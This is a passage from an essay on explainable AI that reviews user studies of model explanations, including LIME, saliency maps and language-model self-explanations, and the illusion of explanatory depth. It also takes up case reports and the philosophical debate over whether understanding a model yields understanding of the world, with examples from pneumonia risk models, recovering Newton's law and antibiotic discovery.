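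A second experiment, with lower prices, gave much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than earlier groups had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the weights put them at almost no disadvantage. A loan officer busy checking the lender's arithmetic could likewise overlook something strange on the application.

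These results fit the later evidence on decisions. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of many studies, people did better with an AI system that explained its answers than with no help, but the explanations added little to what people gained from the answers alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The explanations may still have improved people's understanding, because someone can understand a model better without making better decisions with it.

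### Predicting opaque models

Hase and Bansal studied neural networks that users couldn't follow directly. In their experiment, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics predicted how one network would classify film reviews and how another would classify people as having high or low incomes. They made predictions before and after seeing explanations and gave 2,166 answers in all. The researchers compared five explanation methods, including LIME.

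LIME raised the students' accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by nearly 10 points, from an average of 63 per cent. No other improvement was statistically significant. The researchers reported 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance even if no method worked, so the two successes are only modest evidence.

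An explanation can be no help with the question someone is asking. In one case, the network classified as favourable a review that began "A bittersweet film". A method called Anchor, which looks for features that nearly guarantee an output, picked out the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict how the network would classify an altered review that began "A teary film" and had a few other changes. Anchor's explanation had no bearing on a review without the word "bittersweet", and sufficient feature sets have the same limitation. The network classified the altered review as unfavourable, and students got only 7 of 13 answers right after seeing explanations from the various methods.

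Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test six kinds of map that highlight the important parts of an image. Participants studied images with the network's verdicts, and most also saw maps. They then predicted its verdicts on new images, this time without maps. One task used a network that told wolves from huskies by the background. After three rounds of training, people who had seen the most helpful maps were right 84 per cent of the time, and people who had seen no maps were right 63 per cent of the time. On a task with leaves from two plant families, the same comparison gave 86 and 79 per cent. No kind of map helped on the third task, which used a network that often confused two species of fox.

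Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed with the foxes because they show which part of an image affected a network's output, but not which feature of that part did. Snow and grass look different, so someone who learns that the background matters can guess which feature was important. This is harder with the ears of two similar animals, because a highlighted ear could mean that its shape, width or colour was important. The researchers also measured how alike the highlighted regions looked for the two classes in each task, and maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. With only three tasks this is weak evidence, but maps of electrocardiograms also fail to show which feature of a highlighted region was important.

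Computer scientists often judge maps by faithfulness scores, which they calculate without testing users. Colin and colleagues found that these scores didn't predict which maps would help people. However, they compared existing methods, which differ in many ways besides faithfulness.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which varied only how accurate the explanations were. 200 people saw wavy lines supposedly sorted into two classes by an AI. There was no AI, and the researchers had created the classes by adding a peak to each line in one and a dip to each line in the other. The lines had plenty of other peaks and dips, so participants needed the explanations' highlighting to find the one that mattered. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighting partly off that peak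 or dip.

Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Highlighting on target | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, but the bottom two did clearly worse than the group with perfect highlighting. When 70 per cent of the highlighting was on target, participants did little better than guessing. A user who learns that an explanation is "mostly faithful" therefore can't assume that it will be almost as useful as a fully faithful one.

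Even with perfect highlighting, some people did very well while others stayed close to chance. When the researchers asked this group afterwards what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 mentioned the peaks or dips. Another 31 named something else, and six gave no pattern. Across the experiment, some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern.

The person in Lipton's orrery example understands the motion of Mars but can't put it into words, whereas these participants gave an answer that was false. They may have used the peaks and dips without realising it, or used some other cue that happened to work fairly well. A few may have been lucky, since a person who guesses on 20 lines has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 right.

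### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to grasp than highlighting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions and the answers from GPT-4, an older model. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer.

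With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, but a gain of two percentage points is tiny and, with so few volunteers, could easily be due to chance.

The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was so small. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

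How well explanations help users predict a model's behaviour also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

Some researchers save time by using language models in place of human participants. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models read another model's explanation of its behaviour and predicted what it would do in altered cases. The ordinary explanations did not improve their predictions. When the researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained model made confident, specific claims about what would change its behaviour, and many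 of them were false.

In Hong and Roth's experiment, language models also made predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15. It would be risky to assume that people would respond in the same way, because on the two-answer questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched the human one only about 60 per cent of the time.

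### The illusion of explanatory depth

Trout argued that people can feel they understand something when they don't, and psychologists have measured how much people overestimate their understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote detailed, step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, because people discovered while writing that they knew less than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

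People were less overconfident about facts, such as the capitals of countries, and about procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. Anyone who tries to name a capital finds out at once whether they know it, but a vague idea of how a zip works can seem complete until somebody asks for the details. Rozenblit and Keil also found more overconfidence about devices with a larger share of their parts visible. They suggested that people mistake what they could work out by looking at the device for what they already know. A chart of a model's features might lead users to make the same mistake.

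In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using explanations of AI. They gave SHAP scores for individual predictions to people without technical training, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. With the lending rule, for example, someone who sees Vera's scores of −1/3, +1/6 and −1/3 might feel that they know the rule until somebody asks them to apply it to an applicant with a job, a missed payment and no savings.

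Other experiments found that ratings were a poor guide to ability. Hase and Bansal asked students whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that higher ratings correlated with more accurate predictions. A combination of several explanations was among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve the students' predictions. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with perfect highlighting. Users of real models don't know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't know whether to trust their feeling about it.

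Even an explanation with no content may satisfy people. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a program that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got "placebic" explanations, which had the form of an explanation but gave no information. A placebic letter from the lender might read "We refused your application because our system decided against it." The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

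*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to judge how well a system performed. Colin and colleagues gave some participants maps unrelated to the network, and on two of the three tasks these people predicted its outputs slightly less accurately than people without maps.

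Trust seems to follow the feeling of understanding closely. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both users' trust and their sense of understanding. Almost all of the increase in trust (0.239 of 0.255 points) was statistically associated with the increase in felt understanding. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove that one caused the other. If felt understanding did cause the trust, that would be worrying, because users would be trusting a system because of a feeling that often has little to do with what they can show they understand.

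The explanations that best fit Lipton's causal conception may also be harder for users to understand. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that in a loan task, users understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on individual features. One participant found the explanation very helpful but hard to trust, because they didn't know the mechanism behind it.

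### Concepts that people have no words for

Researchers usually explain a model in terms that people already know, as when they label a group of features "Texas". This makes sense on the familiarity conception, but it assumes that the model's concepts match ours. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that they often don't, and that people will need new words to understand AI. A good new word would be precise, but general enough to use in many situations.

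They showed how this might work by adding words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represented each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. Using one of these words in a request controlled the length of the model's response, and another made its responses more varied.

This shows that people can use a new word to control a model, but not that they understand any concept they lacked before, since everyone already knows what a long answer is. A critic could also say that existing words are enough if we combine them. For example, "at least two of three things in the applicant's favour" describes a pattern that has no name. But some of a model's concepts might take pages to describe, and few people could keep such a description in mind while using it.

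In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn unfamiliar concepts from a model. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept only the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples, then selected chess positions that illustrated each one.

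Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, though some improved much more than others.

The players learned from examples, without a definition or a name for the concept, much like the scientists in Lipton's example from Kuhn. The experiment also counts against the familiarity conception, because the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar concepts. The players probably understood the concepts only after practice had made them familiar, as a defender of this conception could reply, but they first had to learn something new from the positions.

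The study tested only four players and compared each one only with their own earlier results. Without another group that studied ordinary chess positions for the same time, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from AlphaZero's concepts and how much from practice. Grandmasters also bring years of training to the task, whereas a loan applicant with no experience of lending can't expect to learn a lender's concepts from a handful of examples.

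### Understanding as a set of abilities

All of these tests except the ratings ask people to do something. Some researchers therefore treat understanding as a set of abilities, which they can measure without settling what understanding is. One list has six abilities: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining them, and designing such a system. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding more broadly into comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Either can be shallow or deep. An officer who can change the lender's cut-off when asked has shallow enabledness, while one who can redesign the rule so that savings count for less than a job has deeper enabledness.

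An ability is still only evidence of understanding. People can predict the lender's program perfectly by memorising all eight verdicts, or repeat an explanation without understanding it. Researchers can detect both by asking about new cases or asking for the explanation in other words. It is harder to allow for people who understand something but can't express it.

In the apartment experiments, people who saw two weights were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at judging when to believe it. This gap resembles the one Lipton points to in his objection to the reason conception. Researchers therefore can't measure how well people understand a model by how much they rely on it, though the result doesn't prove that Lipton was right about the meaning of "understanding".

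Counterfactual simulation is the most direct test of understanding in the causal sense. Suppose that people in certain districts miss more payments, and an officer has learned to predict the program's refusals from applicants' addresses. She could do well in forward simulation. But she would probably expect the program to decide differently if the same applicant had a different address, and she would be wrong, because the program doesn't use addresses.

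A test of unification should ask people to apply a pattern, as the grandmasters did, to cases that look different from the ones they have studied. It could also ask them to say what the cases have in common. Baer and colleagues found that people can have one of these abilities without the other, so a researcher who tests only one may get a misleading result.

These experiments reveal little about necessity, because researchers ask users what a model will do, not whether it could have done anything else. A researcher could ask Vera whether *any* applicant with no job and a missed payment could get the loan. She could correctly answer "no" just by repeating what somebody had told her. To show that she sees why, she would have to point out that savings add only one point and the missed payment takes away two.

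If understanding were just a matter of things no longer seeming strange, users' ratings of their own understanding would measure it well. The test in Chromik's study took away nothing that people had been able to do, so it is more natural to say that they found out how little they had understood all along. A defender of the familiarity conception could still say that they did understand the model until the test made it seem strange again.

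## Case reports: what people have learned about the world from models

A grandmaster who learns a concept from AlphaZero learns something about chess as well as about the program, because the program plays by the same rules as people. With most models, it is harder to learn about the world by understanding the model. A doctor may understand exactly why a model predicts diabetes for a certain patient without knowing why people get diabetes.

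In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that link uncertainty limits what people can understand from neural networks more than the networks' opacity does. She uses the term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about.

### Coins on a checkerboard

Her simplest example is a model anyone can follow, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1971. Two types of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of two races, and the empty squares stand for vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other type. The coins end up in separate blocks, even though each would have stayed where it was with only 30 per cent of its neighbours like itself.

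Schelling's model was completely transparent, but in 1971 it couldn't explain why any city was segregated, because nobody had evidence that the preferences it assumed determine where people live. Limited evidence appeared about twenty years later. If researchers had instead found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have been just as easy to follow but wouldn't have explained segregation in any real city.

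Sullivan also thinks that people can ignore much of how a model works. To learn about segregation from Schelling's model, nobody needs to know which programming language it runs in or what route a particular coin took. But she accepts that someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and separated boards come out could learn very little. She thinks deep networks are less opaque than that, because engineers know how they trained and tested them, and saliency maps give a rough idea of what a network relies on. The point about saliency maps is shaky, since some of them hardly change when researchers scramble the network.

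### Three opaque networks

In her main argument, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One is "deep patient", which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested its forecasts of 78 medical problems on 76,214 patients, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested didn't distinguish those who would get it. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes its link to the causes of disease uncertain.

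The link is much stronger for a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so they can use the network to help explain why a patient needs a biopsy. This works mainly for white patients, because the training photographs showed mostly white skin.

At the other extreme is a network that Wang and Kosinski trained in 2018 on photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which for 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network partly relied on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which prenatal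 hormones don't explain. Sullivan adds that much of the other evidence counts against the theory.

She concludes that something other than opacity must explain the difference in how much people can understand with these networks. The contrast shows that link uncertainty matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because all three networks are opaque. Testing that would require comparing a readable model with an opaque one that had the same link to the world.

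### Learning what could be so

Sullivan says a model can give a "how-possibly" explanation even without evidence linking it to the real phenomenon. For example, Schelling's coins show how a city *could* become segregated through people's mild preferences alone. This fits the knowledge of possibility in Lipton's 2009 list, since Schelling's explanation would be good if it were true.

Deep patient fits less well. It shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from past medical records. According to Sullivan, it also explains how this is possible, but Lipton's merely possible explanations had definite content, such as a rigged boxing match, and the network's success doesn't offer even a possible cause of schizophrenia. To get one, somebody would have to find out what the network relies on and describe it.

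Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*. They think her claim is right but modest if "understanding" is meant in a weak sense. But if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, they argue, our poor understanding of networks limits what we can understand with them.

I think they are right, partly because of how scientists reduce link uncertainty. Sullivan says the melanoma network might discover new visual patterns, which researchers could then investigate. But they can't investigate a pattern until they know what it is, and finding out takes some insight into the network. So opacity can keep a link uncertain.

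Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, take a position close to Sullivan's. They grant that networks are hard to understand but deny that neuroscientists who use them have to give up understanding to get better predictions.

### Pneumonia and asthma

A well-known medical case comes close to the comparison missing from Sullivan's argument. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program learned a set of readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying.

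Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that trusted the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death would have sent these patients home without the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers decided not to try the network on patients because it had probably picked up the same pattern and might have picked up others that nobody could see.

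Rich Caruana, who had trained that network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015, using the records of 14,199 patients with 46 features for each. Their new model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, much like the lending score, but a contribution can follow a curve, and some come from pairs of features. People can graph each contribution. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see the mistake on the graph and remove it.

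The model was right about the records, in which patients with asthma had died less often. But nobody could have learned why from the model alone, because its features described the patients and not the care they later received. Doctors supplied the causal knowledge because they already knew that asthma is dangerous and how hospitals treat it. The model gave them only a pattern to investigate, which people who knew less about medicine might have mistaken for a discovery about asthma.

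The case also counts against Sullivan's view that opacity matters little. The network and the readable rules came from the same records, so their link to the world was about equally uncertain, but only the rules gave anyone a specific reason to doubt that link.

### The law of gravity from thirty years of orbits

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues reported that they had recovered Newton's law of gravity from data on the solar system. They trained a network on thirty years of movements of the sun, the planets and the larger moons. It calculated a force between each pair of bodies, added up the forces on each one, and worked out how that body would accelerate. The researchers then used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches through combinations of simple mathematical operations for a short formula that fits. The formula for the network's forces was equivalent to Newton's law:

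F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The method also estimated the masses, which the researchers hadn't supplied.

Replacing thirty years of positions with one short formula clearly improves unification. The formula also gives causal knowledge, because anyone who understands it can work out what would happen if a planet were twice as heavy or twice as far away. But physicists had had both for more than three hundred years. By the distinction Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) draw in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, this was verifying that a model had learned a concept scientists expected, rather than discovering a new one.

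Lemos and colleagues also gave the network a good deal of help by building in Newton's second and third laws of motion and assuming that the force doesn't depend on where the bodies are in space or which way they are facing. The network then had to find only how the force depends on mass and distance. Newton's own unification was also much wider. He used the same law for falling apples and tides, and records of planetary motion can't show that it applies to apples.

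Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, raises a similar doubt about other work in physics, including symbolic regression. He sees symbolic regression as a promising way to get from a network to an explanation, but notes that the successes used data that physicists already understood well. Getting an explanation may be much harder with data that nobody understands.

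### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

A network can predict orbits very well without containing anything like Newton's law. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate at predicting where the planets would go next. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to give the force acting on a planet. If it had predicted orbits by something like Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy.

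The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers applied symbolic regression to its predicted forces, they got a complicated formula that looked nothing like the law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

This test is indirect because it shows only what the network carries over to a new task, so some part of the network might still contain usable information about forces. But the result is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a unified law that people can extract. The network's users gained a good reason to believe its forecasts but no understanding of gravity. If they had trusted the formulas, they would have believed several false laws.

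Lemos's network probably succeeded where this one failed because of what the researchers had built into it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, shows the same effect on a small scale with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Johannes Kepler used. One of Freeborn's systems fits the planet's position in the sky directly to the date. It reproduces the recorded positions and fills in the gaps between them, but nobody can read the shape of the orbit from it. His other system can fit only the kind of orbit Kepler proposed. It gives Mars an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093, and correctly puts the Martian year at about 687 days. Freeborn acknowledges that it didn't discover that orbits are ellipses, because he had built that in.

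### Dust particles and a new class of antibiotics

Unlike the researchers in both gravity studies, Wentao Yu and colleagues at Emory University didn't know what they were looking for when they studied dusty plasma in 2025. Dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. The gas affects how the particles push and pull on each other, so the force one particle exerts on another needn't be equal and opposite to the force it gets back.

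The physicists tracked particles in three dimensions in the laboratory and trained a model on their paths. They gave it separate parts for the forces between particles and the forces from the surroundings, so that they could read off each kind. The model accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data. It also showed that two assumptions theorists often make are inaccurate: that a particle's charge is proportional to its size, and that the gas weakens the force between particles over the same distance whatever their size.

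As a check, the researchers estimated the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed. This supports the model as a whole but doesn't separately test either surprising result. Even so, people gained more than a lead, since they learned how the forces in the experiment depend on a particle's size, and forces are causes. Unusually, the link between model and phenomenon was also fairly secure from the start, because the researchers designed the model to represent forces and trained it on measurements of the particles they wanted to understand.

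An older study is a clearer example of people interpreting a model and then testing the resulting hypothesis. In a search for new antibiotics published in 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and for harm to human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to make predictions for about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, they searched for a part of the molecule that could keep the predicted antibiotic activity high on its own. This is much like looking for a sufficient feature set, but without a proof that the set is sufficient.

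They hypothesized that compounds sharing such a part would form a class of antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds, and the ones that worked came disproportionately from the predicted classes. One class was effective against bacteria that resist the drug methicillin, and it reduced infections in mice.

People gained some unification from this, since a shared part groups many compounds into one class. They also gained causal knowledge, because giving the drug to infected mice is an intervention. But the shared part doesn't explain how the drug kills bacteria. The researchers needed other experiments, which suggested that the drug disrupts the flow of protons across the bacterial membrane.

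Both Sullivan and her critics can cite this case as support. The experiments reduced the link uncertainty, as she recommends, but the researchers had to interpret the networks first to know which classes to test.

### The attempts nobody hears about

These cases are hard to generalise from because researchers seldom write up hypotheses that came from a model and then failed in the laboratory, and journals seldom publish them. If only successes were published, the published cases would look the same whether one attempt in fifty succeeded or all of them did. The 283 compounds in the antibiotic study are useful partly because they include the ones that didn't work, but nobody has a similar count of successful and failed projects.

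A further problem with studies that rediscover a known law is that researchers can use their knowledge of the law to choose the data and the built-in assumptions, and to tell when the search has gone wrong. Someone looking for an unknown law can't do this and might publish one of the false formulas.

A success also doesn't show how much the interpretation contributed. Chemists might have noticed the new class of antibiotics just by looking through the compounds that the networks ranked highest. To find out, researchers could give one team the networks' predictions and another the same predictions plus an interpretation, have both teams write down their hypotheses before testing them, and publish every result.

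### Can people explain a network by unification?

The law of gravity unifies the movements of the planets. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain a network's *outputs* in the same way.

The dispute began when Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argued in *What is Interpretability?* that ordinary accounts of scientific explanation already apply to networks. They considered Hempel's arguments from laws, his version for statistical laws, Salmon's causal account, and a more recent account based on mechanisms. On each account, they said, making an explanation more complex may make it harder to understand, but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. For example, replacing one law in a valid argument with ten laws that together imply it makes the argument longer, but the argument is still valid. A network's weights and the details of an input can therefore explain an output, even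 if there are millions of weights.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replied that they had left out unification, for which complexity does matter. He took their own example, a network that classifies images of breast tissue by density. By Kitcher's standards, the network does well on strictness, because only pixel values can go in the blanks of its argument pattern. But its conclusions are all about breast tissue, and it needs a huge number of premises, including every weight in a network with 17 layers of one type alone. Prasetya argued that the network gives us no unifying explanation unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow. He thinks the same is true of AI systems in general.

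Unification is meant to reduce the number of facts we have to accept separately, and each of the network's weights is such a fact. This would be true even if the network's whole calculation, however long, counted as a single pattern like the lender's inequality, as a critic could argue.

*Interpretability and Unification* (Erasmus and Brunet, 2022) gave two answers. One is that a less unifying explanation may add less to our understanding but is still an explanation. I doubt that Kitcher could accept this. Deriving heights from shadows also unifies our beliefs to some extent, so if some unification were enough, the shadow would explain the flagpole's height, which he denies.

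Their more promising answer is to look for unification in theories about networks in general, instead of in the weights of one network. The design of the breast-tissue network also works for sorting photographs into more than a thousand categories, and engineers train many different systems by the same procedure. Interpretability methods are general too, since researchers can approximate many different networks with small decision trees. Erasmus and Brunet acknowledge that AI research may not yet have a unifying theory like Newton's or Darwin's.

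This shows that the *methods* are unified, but Prasetya was asking for more. The same method may approximate two networks with two trees that have nothing in common, which would leave the user with two separate explanations and no pattern that covers both.

### What a network unifies and what its user does

Freeborn asks instead whether networks themselves unify what they model. He uses a deliberately thin notion of understanding that doesn't require a mind. Roughly, a system understands some property of a thing if it contains a model that tracks real regularities in that thing and can derive reliable predictions from that model without having memorised the answers. By this standard, he argues, networks often understand things. But he thinks their understanding is usually "fractured", and that it falls short of the scientific ideal partly because it is only weakly unifying.

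He explains this with an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, that evidence for one part of a unified hypothesis also supports the other parts. Votsis calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if it just joins independent claims, each with its own evidence. Friedman had a similar worry about joining unrelated laws with "and".

Freeborn illustrates the difference with a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The right answer for 110 and 5, for example, is 2. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and he trained the network on 60 per cent of them. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest, as we would expect if it had mostly memorised them. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. By then its scores for the possible answers showed a simple mathematical pattern based on the sum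 of the two numbers. The same rule now produced all its right answers, whereas before the change a right answer for one pair had been little evidence that the network would be right about another.

Freeborn thinks most networks are more like the earlier stage. He cites a study of language models that found they do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works for some problems. He argues plausibly that this should be common, because a large network can fit its training data in many patchwork ways, and training rewards it for making few errors regardless of how many principles it uses.

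His evidence that fractured understanding is *typical* is weaker. He works through only four examples himself, and in the one about remainders the network ends up with a single rule. Claude, too, used one addition feature for sums, star tables and journal dates, which is more unified than its outputs suggest. Nobody has a measure of unification that researchers could use to compare many networks and count how many have fractured understanding.

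On the earlier dispute, Freeborn agrees with Prasetya about typical networks, and with Erasmus and Brunet that some networks settle on simple, general structures. But this moves from what people can explain about a network to what the network has unified, and one can occur without the other. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, keep the two separate by asking both how far machine-learning systems understand biology and how far they help people understand it.

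Once trained, Freeborn's network applies one rule to every pair of numbers, but someone who sees only its answers has just a long table of results. That person gains unification only when a researcher finds the rule and explains it. Lemos's network, by contrast, calculated gravitational forces with a large collection of weights that doesn't amount to a law, but the people who studied it ended up with a one-line equation.
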